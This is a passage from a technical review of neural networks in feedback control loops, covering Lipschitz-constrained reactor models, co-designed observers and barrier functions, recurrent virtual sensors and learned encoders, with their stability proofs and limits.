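*Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks* (Tan and Wu, 2023) tests this on a simulated chemical reactor that has to stay at an unstable operating point. Tan and Wu added noise to the training data and compared ordinary ReLU networks with networks whose hidden layers have a spectral norm of 1 and use GroupSort activations.

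| Neurons per hidden layer | Noise in training | Test error, ordinary | Test error, constrained | Lipschitz constant, ordinary | Lipschitz bound, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.1 | 0.0046 | 0.000036 | 245 | 1.12 |
| 1,280 | 0.1 | 0.0069 | 0.000039 | 268 | 1.12 |
| 640 | 0.2 | 0.0169 | 0.000021 | 251 | 1.11 |
| 1,280 | 0.2 | 0.0310 | 0.000014 | 929 | 1.11 |

The ordinary networks' errors were 42 to 77% of the variance of the training noise, which suggests they had learned much of the noise along with the signal. With the ordinary 640-neuron network trained on the weaker noise, the controller failed to bring the reactor properly to its operating point, and its commands oscillated strongly. With the constrained network, the controller gave nearly the same commands as one that used the reactor's exact equations.

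The limit didn't reduce accuracy, although it did in the audio and image denoisers. This is probably because the network predicts the state only 3.6 seconds ahead. The state changes little in that time, so the correct function returns its input almost unchanged and has a Lipschitz constant near 1 anyway. The formal stability guarantee comes from additional constraints in the controller, which force a Lyapunov function to decrease. The study didn't test sensor noise during operation.

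The observer network in *Neural Network-based Co-design of Output-Feedback Control Barrier Function and Observer* (Jagabathula, Basu and Jagtap, 2025) is closer to the position of a denoiser. It estimates the complete state from partial measurements, and is trained together with two other networks, a controller that acts on the estimate and a barrier function that separates safe from unsafe states. The barrier function is positive or zero at the start and negative in every unsafe state, so the system stays safe if the function can't fall below zero.

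The barrier depends on both the true and the estimated state, so the proof doesn't need the estimate to become accurate. It covers every pair of true and estimated states in the region, even when the estimate is far from the true state. Some other methods first limit the estimator's error, then design a controller or a run-time safety filter to tolerate it.

Training checks the safety conditions only at sample points, but Lipschitz constants also limit how much the conditions can change between samples. For a pendulum, every point of the region lay within 0.0193 of a sample, and the conditions could change by at most 2.776 times that distance, or 0.0536. They held at the samples with a margin of 0.0538, so they held throughout the region. A more sensitive network would have needed more closely spaced samples.

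Training took about 2.5 hours for systems with two state variables and 5.5 hours for one with three, and Jagabathula and colleagues expect the time to grow exponentially. They proved that the systems stay in a safe region, but not that the systems settle at a target. Their sensors measure only some of the state variables, but measure them without noise.

### Learned components between sensor and controller

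Some stability proofs include a network between the sensor and the controller. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems with Gated Recurrent Neural Network-based Virtual Sensors* (2025) analyses a loop of plant, controller and virtual sensor. The network is an estimator with memory. Like the fuel sensor described earlier, it is not a denoiser.

The proof rewrites all three components as one linear system connected to a set of simple nonlinear functions, then applies a Lyapunov argument to the whole. The usual gated recurrent networks don't fit this form because they multiply internal signals by each other, so the paper introduces a gated network that does. A designer who wants such a proof for a recurrent denoiser may likewise have to choose its architecture to suit the proof.

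*Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) studies a learned encoder, which compresses the state before the controller uses it. For a linear plant and a linear encoder, the paper proves that the loop is stable if the encoder's approximation error is small enough. The tolerable error depends on how strongly the plant and the controller amplify signals, as in the small-gain argument.

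In such a proof, a denoiser has an advantage over a virtual sensor or an encoder because its output is the same quantity as its input. A designer can therefore start with a controller that works on raw readings and limit only what the denoiser removes, which isn't possible with the other two.
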